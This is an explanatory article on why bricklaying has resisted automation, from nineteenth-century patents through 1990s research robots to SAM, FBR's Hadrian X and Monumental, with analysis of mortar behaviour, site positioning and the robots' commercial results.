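# Robotic bricklayers and the limits of automating physical work

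## Potter's essay and a century of bricklaying machines

A bricklaying robot is a machine that sets all or most of the bricks or blocks in a masonry wall, one after another. Inventors have patented such machines since at least 1875, but nearly all of them failed commercially. A few recent ones build walls for paying customers, but most masonry is still laid by hand. People who think about automation keep returning to bricklaying because it looks like a job that machines should have taken over long ago, and whatever prevented that may also slow AI's progress in other physical work.

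A brick is a small unit of fired clay. A block is larger, usually hollow and made of concrete. Mortar, a mix of water, sand and a cement-like binder, goes between the units to bed and join them. In the United States, builders generally use brick for decoration and block to carry the load. A machine that lays bricks may be no use for laying blocks, and vice versa.

Brian Potter, who writes Construction Physics, a newsletter about the technology and economics of building, asked why bricklaying is still manual in an essay called "Where Are the Robotic Bricklayers?" The essay dates from 2021, no later than the start of August, because a New Savanna blog post of 8 August, *Why hasn't a brick-laying robot been invented?* (2021), quotes it at length along with a reader's comment of 3 August. Potter begins with how easy the job looks. A masonry building takes tens or hundreds of thousands of nearly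 identical units, and the mason sets each one the same way, applying mortar and placing the unit beside the last. Since the units and joints are all the same size, the position of each brick can almost be calculated from the position of the one before. The work is also punishing, especially with block, which requires hours of heavy lifting, so there are reasons beyond wages to want a machine. The job has stayed manual, in short, because wet mortar requires whoever is setting the brick to make constant small corrections.

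### Machines that rolled along the wall

Potter's record begins with patents from 1899, 1904 and 1924, but Charles Franke of New York had patented a hand-cranked machine on 19 January 1875. His specification, *Improvement in brick-laying machines* (on Google Patents), is detailed enough to follow part by part.

Franke's machine sat on rollers on top of the unfinished wall. A rope ran from one end of the wall to the other and passed round a pulley in the middle of the frame, so that turning a crank hauled the machine along. The same crank drove two shafts through gears. The front shaft carried arms that pushed the lowest brick out of a loaded box. A hinged flap held up the brick's leading end until the back end was clear, and the brick then dropped more or less flat onto the wall. The rear shaft turned a wheel with hollows in its rim, which carried mortar down from a second box and threw it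 over the bricks already laid. A trailing plate spread the mortar for the next row. Plates on either side kept the machine on course and scraped off any mortar that squeezed out. At the end of the wall, the operator swapped the two boxes and cranked back the other way.

The machine is neatly designed, but it doesn't measure anything, so if a brick landed crooked, the next row went on top of it. The specification includes no way to get mortar into the vertical joints between bricks or to turn a corner.

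Potter describes the later patents in much the same way, as machines that would spread a layer of mortar and place bricks at fixed intervals without determining where each brick needed to go. The 1904 patentee, John Thompson (spelled Thomson in other histories), received two more patents for bricklaying machines, in 1918 and 1926. It is unclear how many of these machines were built. One that did exist belonged to John Henry Knight, a wealthy English landowner and engineer better known for an early petrol car. Surrey Museums' *John Henry Knight* lists a brick-laying device among his inventions. Knight's machine couldn't build corners either, but a wall it built reportedly still stands at a school in Surrey.

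Newspapers of the period were less cautious than Potter. Feilding Star's *A Bricklaying Machine* (1905) told New Zealand readers that P. H. Loud of South Carolina had a machine that did the work of a dozen bricklayers with two or three men feeding it, skipped doors and windows on command, and was certain to come into general use. Papers Past's *Bricklaying Machine* (1928) reported that a New Zealander's machine could lay 5,000 bricks a day and that large contractors in Sydney were deeply interested, though some preferred not to comment until they had seen it. Lake County Mail's *Robot Bricklayers* (1947) reported that an American machine with ten operators could lay 100,000 bricks in an eight-hour day. That is about three and a half bricks every second, which is hard to believe unless the machine set whole rows at once.

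These reports mostly repeat inventors' hopes and are poor evidence of what any machine did. The Lake County Mail, however, mentions an "electric bricklayer" that a Glasgow firm produced in the 1920s. It says the machine could lay 10,000 bricks a day and that builders used it on a large housing scheme in the city. Potter thinks the mechanical bricklayers never got far beyond demonstrations. If the Glasgow story is right, at least one of them did, and something other than an inability to build a wall must explain its disappearance. But a single sentence in a provincial paper on the other side of the world, twenty years after the event, is weak evidence.

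Google Patents' *Brick laying machine*, an American patent filed in 1929, is cited by later patents from 1952, 1965, 1977 and 1994. The best-documented machine of these decades is the Motor Mason, a British device recorded in a one-minute newsreel. Construction Manager's *Motor Mason, the 1960s bricklaying 'robot', discovered in British Pathé archive* dates the film's cinema release to May 1967 and places it in Shenfield, Essex. The machine ran on rails beside the wall, spread mortar and laid bricks, and the crew raised it as the wall grew. According to the commentary, one bricklayer and two unskilled men would work "five to ten times faster" with it than by hand.

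A machine like this is best judged by crew productivity, which is output divided by the number of people needed to produce it, including those who load the machine and tidy up after it. Taken at face value, the newsreel's claim means that each of the three people produced between 1.7 and 3.3 times as much as a bricklayer, and that was on a straight wall. The comparison is a little unfair to the machine, since bricklayers working by hand have labourers too. Even a gain of that size would have been well worth having, if it was real.

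### The robot arms of the 1980s and 1990s

In the late 1980s, university engineers tried again with robot arms. In principle, an arm with sensors and a computer could find a brick, work out where it belonged and correct its own placement, which the earlier machines could not do. Bricklaying robots became an academic sub-field for a while. Potter lists Slocum's work of 1988, a Finnish project of 1989, the Japanese system SMAS, a German group under Pritschow and the European project ROCCO. Potter finds that most got no further than technical descriptions, though a few reached prototypes. At least one researcher gave up and declared general-purpose construction robots infeasible for the foreseeable future.

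The original papers largely support this, and they also show how much of the job each group set aside to make progress on the rest. *Masonry Construction by an Experimental Robot* (Chamberlain, Ala and colleagues, 1992) surveys the field at the time. The Finnish proposal was to machine the bricks to fine tolerances and glue them. An Israeli robot stacked 27-kilogram gypsum blocks dry, with reinforcement added to the wall afterwards. A Russian group did plan to use mortar, applying it to the underside of each brick and injecting the vertical joints later.

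Chamberlain's own team, at City University in London, wanted to build with ordinary British bricks and blocks. These vary in size and chip easily, so the wall needs joints 10 to 12 millimetres thick to absorb the differences, and glue is unsuitable. Their robot hung from a gantry and could position itself to within half a millimetre, over a space large enough for a wall two metres high. Before the robot picked up a brick, a conveyor with ultrasonic sensors measured it and a camera checked it for damage. The camera check took 20 seconds per unit on a workstation of the day, though the team estimated that better hardware would cut this to under one second. The mortar dispenser was unfinished, and the robot had only built walls without mortar.

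In Stuttgart, Pritschow, Dalacker and colleagues (1995) set out to develop a robot that could work on a real building site, described in *Technological Aspects in the Development of a Mobile Bricklaying Robot*. They judged the normal 12-millimetre mortar bed unsuitable for automation, so they switched to aerated concrete blocks. These are accurate to a millimetre and so need only a thin film of mortar, which a robot can apply by dipping the block in a tub and drawing it past a toothed scraper. Tests with a laboratory arm worked without major problems, but by the paper's figures aerated blocks had 14.1% of the German market, against 42.9% for conventional brick. Staff also had to survey the floor, set out the pallets and put up reference points before the site robot could start, and a skilled operator then had to supervise it, correct its errors and finish whatever brickwork it couldn't reach.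 Three years later, in *Robotic On-Site Construction of Masonry*, Pritschow, Kurz and colleagues (1998) reported a working prototype, still under a skilled operator's control.

By its developers' account, ROCCO came closest to becoming a product. The project brought together firms and research centres from Germany, Spain and Belgium. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, it aimed to assemble blocks that need no conventional mortar. In *A Robotic System for Automated Masonry*, Gambao, Balaguer and Gebhart (1999) describe two hydraulic arms, one for houses and one for industrial buildings, with reaches of 4.5 and 8.5 metres. With a single operator, they could pick up and place a 350-kilogram block, too heavy for a mason to lift unaided, in about 20 seconds. That time excludes moving the robot and preparing its pallets. According to the paper's conclusion, the system was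 entering the market, but Potter, looking back two decades later, found no sign that any machine of this generation had got past the prototype stage on site.

The only system Potter thinks may have gone into production is the Multistone 8000, a German machine that assembled wall panels with human help. It worked in a factory-like setting, where nobody had to move it to the wall.

### Why they stopped

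All this is good evidence that people kept trying to automate bricklaying and that the results didn't sell. The makers of SAM, a bricklaying robot that came to market in 2015, said that many people had patented and even built such machines but that "none have stuck", in the words of Masonry Magazine (2015). The same article puts the first patent in the 1920s, while The B1M's *A Short History of "Bricklaying Robots"* puts it in 1904 and Potter puts it in 1899. The sources disagree even on this date, so the industry probably hasn't kept careful records of why each attempt ended.

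The Motor Mason is a fair test because it is recent enough for people to remember. British Pathé, which owns the film, has no information beyond what the cameraman wrote on the tin. The B1M guesses that the machine may have been cumbersome, prone to breakdowns, or unable to handle corners and windows. A reader who entered the trade in 1964 told Construction Manager that it had trouble with corners, vertical joints and the varying hollows in brick faces, which change how much mortar each brick needs. This is the most specific testimony available, but the reader couldn't say whether the machine failed because it was impractical or because of "Luddite prejudice".

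Falling demand is another candidate. Potter notes that masonry has lost ground as a building method in rich countries, and that interest in automating it has fallen too: there were only a handful of live projects in 2021, against dozens for 3D-printed concrete. The 1967 newsreel already complained that concrete was pushing brick into the background. But this can't explain everything. The Stuttgart group began work amid what they called a "dramatic lack of skilled workers" and expected a building boom, which is about as favourable a market as an inventor could ask for. They also cited their own earlier cost analysis as proof that the robot made economic sense. (Its title was "Limits to Profitability of Automated Masonry".)

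More recent writers have not settled whether bad technique or bad economics held the machines back. Ruttico, Pacini and Beltracchi (2024), in *BRIX*, blame high prices, difficult integration, unpredictable sites, resistance from workers, regulation and unproven returns, without saying which mattered most. Their history of the early machines follows Potter's wording closely, so it adds little as a second opinion. Patents and prototype papers show only that a design existed or that part of it worked in a laboratory. Separating technique from economics would require costs and crew sizes from actual jobs, and almost nobody recorded those for machines built before 2000.

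### Machines that help the mason

Less ambitious machines, which Potter calls masonry assistants, have a better record. The machine carries the weight of the block while a human mason decides where it goes and guides it into place. Potter's earliest example is MAMA, the Mechatronically Assisted Mason's Aid, a gripper on a track-mounted boom that the military tried out in 1994. Chamberlain and colleagues cite a mason's lifting machine from 1991 and thought such devices might lead to full automation. By the end of the decade, European masons were setting blocks of up to 300 kilograms with hydraulic balancers and small cranes, according to Gambao and colleagues, who argued that these methods had reached their limits.

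The machines that lasted were the ones that assist masons. Construction Robotics, the company behind SAM, also sells a lifting arm called MULE, which handles loads of up to 135 pounds (about 60 kilograms). Potter's impression in 2021 was that MULE had done much better than the bricklaying robot. Potter gives no sales figures, and the comparison rests partly on which product the company was promoting on its website, but other reporting is consistent with it. Fortune (2019) found that some masons feared for their jobs when SAM appeared, and that the bricklayers' union welcomed MULE more warmly. This is understandable, since a mason who uses MULE keeps the job and has less back pain. A Canadian firm, FRACO, has adapted a military exoskeleton for the same purpose. One of Potter's readers pointed out that the telescopic handler, a sort of forklift with a long arm, may have done more for masonry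 productivity than any of these, because workers no longer had to carry pallets of block across the site.

The other modest success is in road building. Several companies sell machines that lay a strip of brick paving as they roll along. Paving bricks usually sit on a bed of sand without wet mortar between them, and the surface doesn't have to stand upright like a wall.

### Potter's forecast

Potter leaves open the possibility that bricklaying will be automated. Potter considers masonry closer to automation than most other building methods, since it is one of the few for which a contractor can buy a robot. If the machines became smaller and faster, and could handle corners and finish joints, masonry might gain more than any other building method from general progress in robotics and computer vision.

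The same progress would also help machines that build with timber or steel, which have two advantages over masonry machines. Blocks are heavy, so the equipment to move them will probably always cost more. Even a large block is also a small fraction of a building, so a machine has to place a great many of them. Potter therefore thinks robotic masonry could become popular, perhaps very popular, for a short time before machines that use lighter materials overtake it. The essay gives no dates or probabilities, and Potter calls the question a tough one.

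## Why laying a brick is hard for a machine

Three recent machines have got further than the prototypes of the 1990s, and each leaves a different part of the job to people. SAM (Semi-Automated Mason) lays ordinary clay bricks from a platform that climbs the face of the building. Hadrian X, from the Australian company FBR, is a truck with a long folding boom that lays concrete blocks from above. The Dutch start-up Monumental builds ordinary brick walls with teams of three small wheeled robots. All of these machines have to cope with mortar, keep the wall level, find their position on an open site, and deal with the parts of a wall that aren't a plain run of bricks.

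### Mortar

Fresh mortar behaves partly like a solid and partly like a liquid. Banfill, in *Rheological methods for assessing the flow properties of mortar and related materials*, describes it with the Bingham model, which has two parameters. The yield stress is the push it takes to get the mortar moving at all, and the plastic viscosity is the extra push it takes to make it flow faster:

$$\tau = \tau_0 + \mu\dot\gamma$$

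Here τ is the stress on the mortar, τ₀ the yield stress, μ the plastic viscosity and γ̇ the rate at which the mortar deforms. Because mortar has a yield stress, a lump of it stays on a trowel, while water, which has none, runs off.

Mortar seems to become less viscous when it moves or shakes, although Potter writes the opposite. Dividing the equation by γ̇ gives the mortar's apparent viscosity, μ + τ₀/γ̇, which falls as the mortar moves faster. Stirring may also thin mortar by breaking apart clumps of binder particles. In *Rheology of natural hydraulic limes for masonry repair*, Banfill and Shimizu found that lime mortars resisted a mixer differently as it sped up and as it slowed down, and they attributed the difference to this effect. Vibration makes fresh concrete flow more easily too. Mortar does stiffen on the wall, but because it is resting and the bricks suck water out of it. Potter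 is still right that mortar is awkward for a machine, since the same pump setting can give different results depending on how long the mortar has stood.

The mortar's ingredients matter too. Banfill and Shimizu mixed 11 mortars from four manufacturers' limes and two Scottish sands, and worked out how much water each needed to reach the same consistency. The highest amount, relative to the lime in the mix, was about twice the lowest. Even limes of the same official grade differed by 30 to 55%. Workers on site deal with this by adding water until the mortar handles properly. These were repair mortars from competing brands, so mortar should vary less on a housing site that uses one product, but changing the sand alone affected most of the mixes. The Mortar Industry Association's *Masonry Mortar* also lists site conditions, the composition of the bricks or blocks and workmanship among the factors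 to consider.

SAM uses real mortar and leaves the finishing to masons. Its arm picks up a brick and holds it under a dispenser that applies the mortar, according to NSPE, the American society of professional engineers. Masons call this buttering. When the arm sets the brick down, some mortar squeezes out, and a mason follows to scrape off the excess and strike the joints, pressing them into a neat, compact shape. *How robots are changing the construction industry* (Alsever, 2019) describes 20 masons working with SAM on a naval dormitory in Illinois. They did far less laying and buttering than they once would have, and spent their time on quality and cleaning up joints.

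Hadrian X doesn't have to control mortar because FBR, like several research groups in the 1990s, replaced it. The robot uses a construction adhesive that, according to FBR's *FAQs*, cures in about 45 minutes and is much stronger than mortar. The builder later covers the wall with render or other cladding, which hides the joints, so they don't have to look good.

Monumental kept the mortar and built a better dispenser. Its bricklaying robot has one arm for bricks and another that extrudes mortar through a custom nozzle. Mereu (2026) reports in *How Monumental taught robots to think like masons* that the nozzle varies its vibration and extrusion rate as it works. Given how mortar responds to vibration, this should let the robot compensate for a stiff batch without adding water. In 2024, a human mason still did the pointing, which means smoothing the mortar between bricks, according to Kahn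 (2024) in *Startup emerges from stealth with $25 million for robots that lay bricks*.

### Keeping the wall level

Potter asks why builders mechanised hammering a nail almost completely and laying a brick hardly at all. A nail gun supplies the force while the carpenter positions it, and a slightly crooked nail still holds. A brick sits on soft mortar, so the same push can leave it at a different height or angle each time, and the error carries into the next course (horizontal row of bricks). A consistent error of one millimetre per course would add up to 3.5 centimetres over the 35 or so courses in a storey. Masons avoid this by constantly checking against a string or spirit level and tapping each brick into place.

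In these terms, MULE is like a nail gun, whereas a bricklaying robot also has to supply some of the mason's judgement. Potter compares this with the history of the router, a tool for cutting wood. Machines could make the right motions long before they could adjust them to what was in front of them. Powered routers and milling machines appeared around 1900 and programmable ones around 1950, but a handheld router that corrects its user's movements as it cuts is a recent product.

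SAM's designers also had to account for movement in the platform under the robot. Masonry Magazine's *Masonry Technology* (2015) lists correcting for movement of the arm within milliseconds as a requirement for such a robot. The company's patent, *Brick laying system* by Coller, Peters and Podkaminer (2015), includes a stabiliser that senses disturbances and compensates for them. The stabiliser controls where the arm puts the brick, but it can't guarantee that the brick will stay level as it settles into the mortar. Potter found that workers following SAM still had to tap the occasional brick into place. People also had to inspect the bricks. After SAM built a warehouse wall in Maryland, the warehouse owner told Jones (2015), in *Brick by brick, robot lays foundation for a new future in masonry*, that the makers were working on a vision system but "it still needs a human eye".

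Adhesive doesn't form a deep, soft bed that a block can sink into. But the blocks and the floor under them have to be accurate, as with the Stuttgart robot's thin mortar. Caballar (2022) explains in *This bricklaying robot is changing the future of construction* that FBR designed blocks to suit the robot, with dimensions that keep the wall's thickness consistent. Each block is 12 times the size of a standard brick, so the robot also has far fewer to place per wall.

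Monumental's robots use cameras to identify each brick, measure it and find its corners (Wessling, 2026, *What bricklaying has taught Monumental about robots in construction*). The company also visually inspects each section of wall after the robots build it. This inspection can catch a crooked brick, but probably only after the mortar is too stiff for anyone to straighten it.

### Finding a position on an open site

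A factory robot usually works at a fixed station, and the parts come to it. A building site is unstructured, meaning that it isn't arranged for a machine and its layout, surfaces and weather change. Monumental's chief executive, Salar al Khafaji, told Mereu that even an experienced mason can't look at a brick and know where it goes. Masons first set out the wall with string lines and a total station, a surveying instrument that measures angles and distances, and even then the first brick is hard to place.

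With SAM, a mason does most of this setting out. Cook (2015) describes the procedure in *Lay it again, SAM*. The robot runs along a track on a mast climber, a work platform that rises up a mast beside the wall. The mason stands a target pole at one end of the work area and SAM's laser pole at the other, much as masons set up a string line, and loads a file that maps the pattern of the wall. The mason then takes and enters a few measurements, lines SAM up with the wall and starts it. Once started, the robot can calculate each brick's position from the map and the laser. In ASME's *Safety and Efficiency, Brick by Brick*, the head of Construction Robotics claims that masons can learn to calibrate SAM in five minutes, though the company's full operating course took a week. SAM also depends on the map being accurate. Potter reports that on one job the masons unexpectedly switched to bricks of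 a different size, and someone had to make the map again.

Movement is a harder problem for Hadrian X because its boom now reaches 32 metres, and at that length wind or vibration can easily move the tip by more than the width of a joint. FBR's Dynamic Stabilisation Technology measures the tip's position with lasers and moves the laying head to cancel out the error. FBR told Caballar that the system does this hundreds of times a second, but the company's *Bringing Robotics Out of the Factory* says thousands.

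The lasers need a clear view. In *New Masonry Installation Technology*, Bettinger and McKrill (2022) explain that on taller buildings Hadrian X lays its blocks in a different order so that the wall doesn't come between the trackers and the boom. People also prepare the site, making it much more like a factory. They level the ground, pour the concrete slab and survey it, and the builder supplies three-phase power. Before laying starts, the crew puts up fencing or light curtains to keep people away and measures exactly where the slab is.

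Monumental's robots have to drive among other workers, so they use techniques from self-driving cars to avoid obstacles. Mereu reports that fixed sensor units around the site, which al Khafaji calls mushrooms, track the robots' positions in real time. Wessling describes a mushroom-shaped device called Pathion that provides the site with Wi-Fi, mobile and satellite connections, but doesn't mention tracking. The two may well be the same device. The company's software, Atrium, combines the architect's drawings with 3D models and live data from the site.

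Researchers can study how a robot moves and places bricks without also studying how it handles mortar. *Towards Autonomous Bricklaying Using Boston Dynamics Spot* (Sorensen, vom Hofe and Fitzek, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that carried bricks from a supply area to an assembly area, including outdoors with stairs in between. The robot found its position from printed markers. In ten repeated trials, it stacked a curved wall of 14 wooden bricks without mortar.

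### Corners, openings and supplies

Long blank walls are the most repetitive job in masonry, but most buildings have few of them. At a corner, the bricks must interlock with those of a second wall. A window needs a gap and a lintel, the beam that carries the bricks above the opening. Metal ties fasten the outer layer of brick to the structure behind, and some walls need steel bars and poured concrete inside.

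With SAM, people still do nearly all of this. According to ForConstructionPros, its crew consists of a mason who operates it, a labourer who loads bricks and mortar, and a second mason who fastens the ties, cleans off excess mortar and lays bricks at corners and other difficult spots. Cook says the masons also handle lintels and insulation.

Hadrian X can build corners because its boom reaches the wall from above and isn't limited to one face. It also cuts its own blocks with an internal saw and stores the offcuts for later. In the house described in FBR's presentation, the walls go up "with no human hand touching a brick", but a telehandler loads the pallets beforehand and workers install the lintels, ties, insulation and frames afterwards. When FBR built a two-storey test structure, workers threaded steel bars through the hollow cores of the blocks and poured in the concrete by hand. The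 robot typically needs a crew of two or three to supervise it and fix problems.

Monumental's robots couldn't build corners at first, so the company paid masons to do them. A mason was still fitting the wall ties in 2024. By August 2026, the robots could turn corners, follow patterns, leave gaps for window frames, and stop at the right point for a mason to install a lintel.

Monumental has gone furthest in automating the supply of materials. Its bricklaying robot, Pisa, stays at the wall while a second robot, Petra, brings it bricks and a third, Panama, brings mortar. For upper floors, Pisa drives onto a scissor lift. Al Khafaji told Wessling that much of construction is about moving material. But the robots can only fetch what has already been delivered to the site.

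Even the bricks vary from job to job. Monumental had put a lot of work into training its vision model to recognise bricks, mostly red ones and some lighter colours. A couple of weeks before one of its early jobs, the team learned that the bricks would be pitch black. The model couldn't recognise them, so the team had to collect new images and retrain it. A human bricklayer would hardly have noticed the difference. Al Khafaji uses the story to argue for getting robots onto real sites early, since nobody had thought to plan for black bricks.

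### Changing the task or improving the machine

| Obstacle | SAM | Hadrian X | Monumental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortar | Dispenser butters each brick | Adhesive replaces it | Nozzle adjusts vibration and flow |
| Visible joints | Mason finishes them | Cladding covers them | Mason finishes them (2024) |
| Level | Laser guides the arm; masons tap some bricks | Accurate blocks on a surveyed slab | Cameras measure bricks; company inspects the wall |
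| Position | Laser and poles that a mason sets up | Laser tracking and boom correction | Fixed sensor units |
| Corners | Mason | Robot | Robot; masons at first |
| Lintels and ties | Mason | Other workers | Mason |
| Supply at the wall | Labourer | Boom, from pallets loaded by telehandler | Two supply robots |

Much of Hadrian X's progress came from changing the task. Adhesive removes the need to control mortar, cladding removes the need for neat joints, and large, accurate blocks are easier to level. These are sensible choices, but FBR leaves face brick, the kind that stays visible, to masons, so a customer who wants a traditional brick front still needs a bricklayer. It is less clear how specialized the blocks must be. Caballar reports that FBR designed its own, while the company's current FAQs describe them as standard and off the shelf. The 2022 presentation mentions both "Hadrian-optimized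 blocks" and the standard American size.

Changing the glue or the blocks would not stop the boom from swaying, so FBR had to solve that problem with measurement and control. Construction Robotics did the same on a smaller scale for SAM's moving platform.

Monumental is the best test of how far sensing and control can go, because its robots build ordinary walls from ordinary bricks and wet mortar. Their move from straight runs to corners is real progress on the original task, although the details come mainly from al Khafaji, who has a company to promote. Lintels, wall ties and pointing will be harder to automate this way. Each needs different tools and movements, so even a robot that placed bricks perfectly could not do them.

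## What the robots achieved on building sites

A robot's lay rate, the number of bricks or the area of wall it places in an hour or a day, is a poor guide to how much labour it saves, because people still do part of every wall. Most published rates also come from the firms that make the robots, often from a test that went well. Contracts and accounts are harder to exaggerate, and FBR has to publish its accounts because its shares trade on the Australian stock exchange.

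### SAM and its crew

SAM's best-documented job is the warehouse wall in Frederick, Maryland, in 2015. According to Jones, the robot laid over 4,000 bricks in 22 hours and 48 minutes, while three crews of masons from three companies worked staggered shifts. That is about 175 bricks an hour, or 1,400 in an eight-hour shift. The wall was 18 feet high and 80 feet wide (about 5.5 by 24 metres) and was built of utility bricks, which are larger than standard ones. The job was partly for publicity, as SAM had never run round the clock and the hosts wanted to prove it could. Even so, Alan Richardson, president of the company that owned the warehouse, thought SAM "needs to be a little faster".

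Two years later, Construction Robotics had new software for SAM. ForConstructionPros reported that the robot now laid 350 bricks an hour, up from 150, and about 3,000 a day. The hourly figure is believable for the time the robot is running, because Alsever described SAM setting a brick every eight to 12 seconds on the naval dormitory in Illinois, or 300 to 450 an hour. The daily figure is more doubtful, because it would take more than eight and a half hours at 350 bricks an hour, with no time to reposition the robot, refill it or fix anything.

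ForConstructionPros also put SAM at two to three times the rate of a pair of masons. That makes it four to six times as fast as one mason, who would lay 500 to 750 bricks a day if SAM lays 3,000. But SAM needs two masons and a labourer to work with it, and two masons laying by hand would also have a labourer to bring them bricks. Both crews have three people, so crew productivity only doubles or triples.

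Comparing SAM with a single mason doubles the apparent gain, however fast each is assumed to lay bricks. If SAM laid only 2,000 bricks a day and a mason laid 350 to 400, SAM would be five to almost six times as fast as the mason. But its three-person crew would lay only 2.5 to 2.9 times as many bricks as the same three people working by hand.

Doubling a crew's output would still be a big improvement, but it's less clear that SAM did so on ordinary jobs. The 1,400 bricks per shift at Frederick are within the range that ForConstructionPros' comparison implies for two masons without a robot, although masons would also lay fewer utility bricks in a day than standard ones. In *SAM* (2020), a book about Construction Robotics, Jonathan Waldman describes site problems that had little to do with laying speed, such as a change of brick size and an unbraced wall, which holds up work however fast the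 robot is.

### Who takes the risk

Construction Robotics offered SAM for sale or lease, and in 2017 it had a fleet of four. Alsever reports that the company's machines cost between $75,000 and $500,000, and SAM was presumably near the top of that range. By late 2019 the company had put its technology on 165 job sites in three countries. This total includes sites that used MULE, the company's lifting arm, which probably make up most of it. It is unclear how many SAMs are still working.

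Price was only one obstacle. Contractors have low margins and tight schedules, and a new machine forces them to reorganise the work around it. If the robot breaks down, the contractor who bought it must still finish the wall. Jose Luis Blanco, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, told Alsever that "no one wants to be the first one when it goes south". Workers' resistance seems to have mattered less. The bricklayers' union had reservations about SAM but trained its members to use the machines.

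Some robot makers work as subcontractors. They bring their own machine and crew and charge for the finished wall, so the contractor doesn't have to buy an expensive machine or learn to run it. FBR calls its version "Wall as a Service", and Monumental has worked this way from the start. The maker takes on all the risk of owning and running the robots, and has to find enough work to pay for them.

### Hadrian X in Florida

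Hadrian X lays blocks quickly once it starts. In September 2020 an earlier version averaged 174 blocks an hour while building a non-residential structure at Byford, Western Australia, according to The Market Online's *FBR (ASX:FBR)*. The job still took from one Tuesday to the next, including a weekend when the robot went back to FBR's headquarters. In December 2022 FBR announced it had designed the next model to lay up to 500 blocks, or about 120 square metres of wall, an hour.

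The machines have not reached that speed in any published test. In October 2025 the newest one laid 751 blocks at FBR's own premises, at just over 285 an hour, according to Australian Manufacturing's *FBR completes Factory Acceptance Testing for newest Hadrian unit*. It then set a company record of about 36 square metres an hour, which FBR's *Appendix 4D Half year report* (2026) attributes to large-format blocks. That test structure took one hour and 21 minutes, including nine minutes of delays. The record is less than a third of the hourly area FBR had announced three years earlier, and it would presumably have been lower with smaller blocks.

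The robot's most serious trial on real sites was in Florida in 2024, for CRH Ventures, the venture capital arm of the building materials group CRH. Hadrian X arrived in July and had built the external walls of nine homes by December. FBR's *U.S. Demonstration Program Update* (2024) reports that the robot completed the walls of the eighth home in a single shift with three operators. This included placing the lintels, which, in FBR's earlier description of the process, other workers installed afterwards. FBR also reported that independent checks found that all nine structures met building standards.

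FBR had planned ten homes, and some later accounts give ten as the total. FBR's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) explains that the programme ended at nine and that the robot built another house in February 2025 for PulteGroup, one of the largest American homebuilders.

Building a house in a day with a crew of only three is impressive. The finished walls are also better evidence than a factory test, because the houses had to be fit to live in. But Hadrian X built nine homes in about five months, which is much slower than one a day. Some of that time went on acceptance tests and demonstrations for industry visitors, so it would be unfair to treat this as the robot's normal pace. FBR hasn't shown that Hadrian X can finish one house and start the next the following morning, which it would need to do to make money from its speed.

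CRH Ventures was in the best position to judge the robot, because CRH makes blocks and had watched the robot lay them for months. It paid US$2 million for the programme, and FBR gave it an option to take 49% of a joint venture that would sell robot-built walls across the United States (FBR, 2024). CRH had 45 days after the last house to decide. According to FBR's *Joint Venture Option Period Concludes* (2025), the deadline passed on 16 February 2025 without formal notice that CRH wanted to go ahead. CRH decided not to invest, though its doubts may have been about FBR's finances or the American housing market rather than the robot.

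### FBR's accounts

FBR has since nearly run out of money. Its *Appendix 4E & Unaudited Preliminary Financial Report* (2026) shows revenue of A$551,558 for the year to 30 June 2026, with A$27,814 in cash and accumulated losses of A$204 million at the end of the year. FBR expected its auditors to warn of uncertainty about whether it could stay in business. After the year ended, it borrowed from one of its directors at 2.5% interest a week, or 130% a year before compounding.

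None of the revenue came from building walls. The half-year report lists A$528,661 from selling American-specification Mack trucks that FBR had held in stock, and A$22,897 for development work for the shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries. FBR sold the trucks at cost. Full-year revenue matches first-half revenue to the dollar, so FBR earned nothing from customers between January and June 2026. It also received A$5.6 million from the Australian government's tax incentive for research.

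FBR has also tried to sell its robots. In July 2025 FBR (2025) announced a memorandum of understanding to sell a Hadrian to Habitat NT, a buyer in northern Australia, for A$7.8 million. ShareCafe reported that a similar agreement followed with Fraser Lyne Constructions in New South Wales, at the same price. That agreement isn't binding, and neither sale appears in the accounts. By 23 November 2026, InvestSMART's *FBR Ltd (ASX: FBR)* put the company's market value at about A$7 million, less than the proposed price of one robot.

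FBR has not gone back to building houses either. In February, its *2026 Strategic Milestones and Path to Commercial Scalability* (2026) set a target of walls for at least 20 Australian homes that year. In the same announcement, chief executive Mark Pivac complained that resistance to change in residential construction was "immense". Seven months later, in *A$4m Capital Raising to Drive DST and AI Robotics Programs* (2026), he was still looking forward to sending Hadrian to building sites in Western Australia "to verify the commercial modelling". The company's announcements in October and November were mostly about finance, board changes and Mantis, a welding robot that uses the same stabilisation technology. The target of 20 homes now looks out of reach.

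### How much work a fast robot needs

FBR has one binding contract for walls, with AMOVEO, a modular building company in Victoria, according to Finance News Network's *FBR Secures Binding Agreement for Robotic Wall Construction*. AMOVEO will buy at least 5,400 square metres of wall over 24 months for A$400,000 to A$450,000, including the blocks and adhesive (FBR, 2026).

At the record speed of 36 square metres an hour, the laying would take

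$$\frac{5{,}400\ \text{m}^2}{36\ \text{m}^2/\text{h}} = 150\ \text{hours},$$

or about 19 eight-hour days in two years. The contract is worth 5 to 6% of the price of one Hadrian, before FBR has paid for materials, staff or transport. At that rate, it would take 35 to 39 years for a machine's total sales to match its price.

The record speed is a generous assumption, because FBR set it with large-format blocks on a test structure. Even at a quarter of that speed on site, the laying would take only 600 hours, about 15 working weeks. A robot twice as fast as the record would save FBR 75 hours over two years, which would hardly change the company's prospects.

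AMOVEO is paying A$74 to A$83 per square metre. At those prices, a Hadrian with a full order book, working at record speed, would bring in its full A$7.8 million in 2,600 to 2,900 hours, before costs. That is about a year and a half of full-time laying. To keep it that busy, builders would need to have slabs ready one after another within easy driving distance, with the right blocks already there. Demand and logistics therefore seem to limit FBR more than the speed of the boom does.

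The calculation has weaknesses. A$7.8 million is FBR's asking price for a Hadrian, and the company may be able to build one for much less. The 5,400 square metres are a minimum, and a machine can also serve other customers. The robot's reliability over months of ordinary work is also unknown, so breakdowns might be as big a problem as a lack of orders.

### Monumental sells walls

Monumental has done much better with the same business model and a slower robot. In early 2024, according to Kahn, it had 15 employees and four teams of three robots, and each team laid bricks about as fast as one human mason. By August 2026, Mereu reports, it had 130 employees and more than 150 robots, and had built over 100 homes in the Netherlands and Britain. It raised $32 million in July, bringing its total funding to more than $60 million.

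Nearly half of the homes went up in the three months to July 2026, al Khafaji told Bricks & Bytes in *The Bricklaying Robot That Raised $32M and Built 100 Houses*. The robots have also laid brick for a school, a hotel, a community centre and hundreds of metres of Amsterdam's canal walls. The house count comes from the company, but 100 houses would be hard to invent, and contractors are paying for the work. This robot has moved past the demonstration stage, where nearly every bricklaying robot is said to end.

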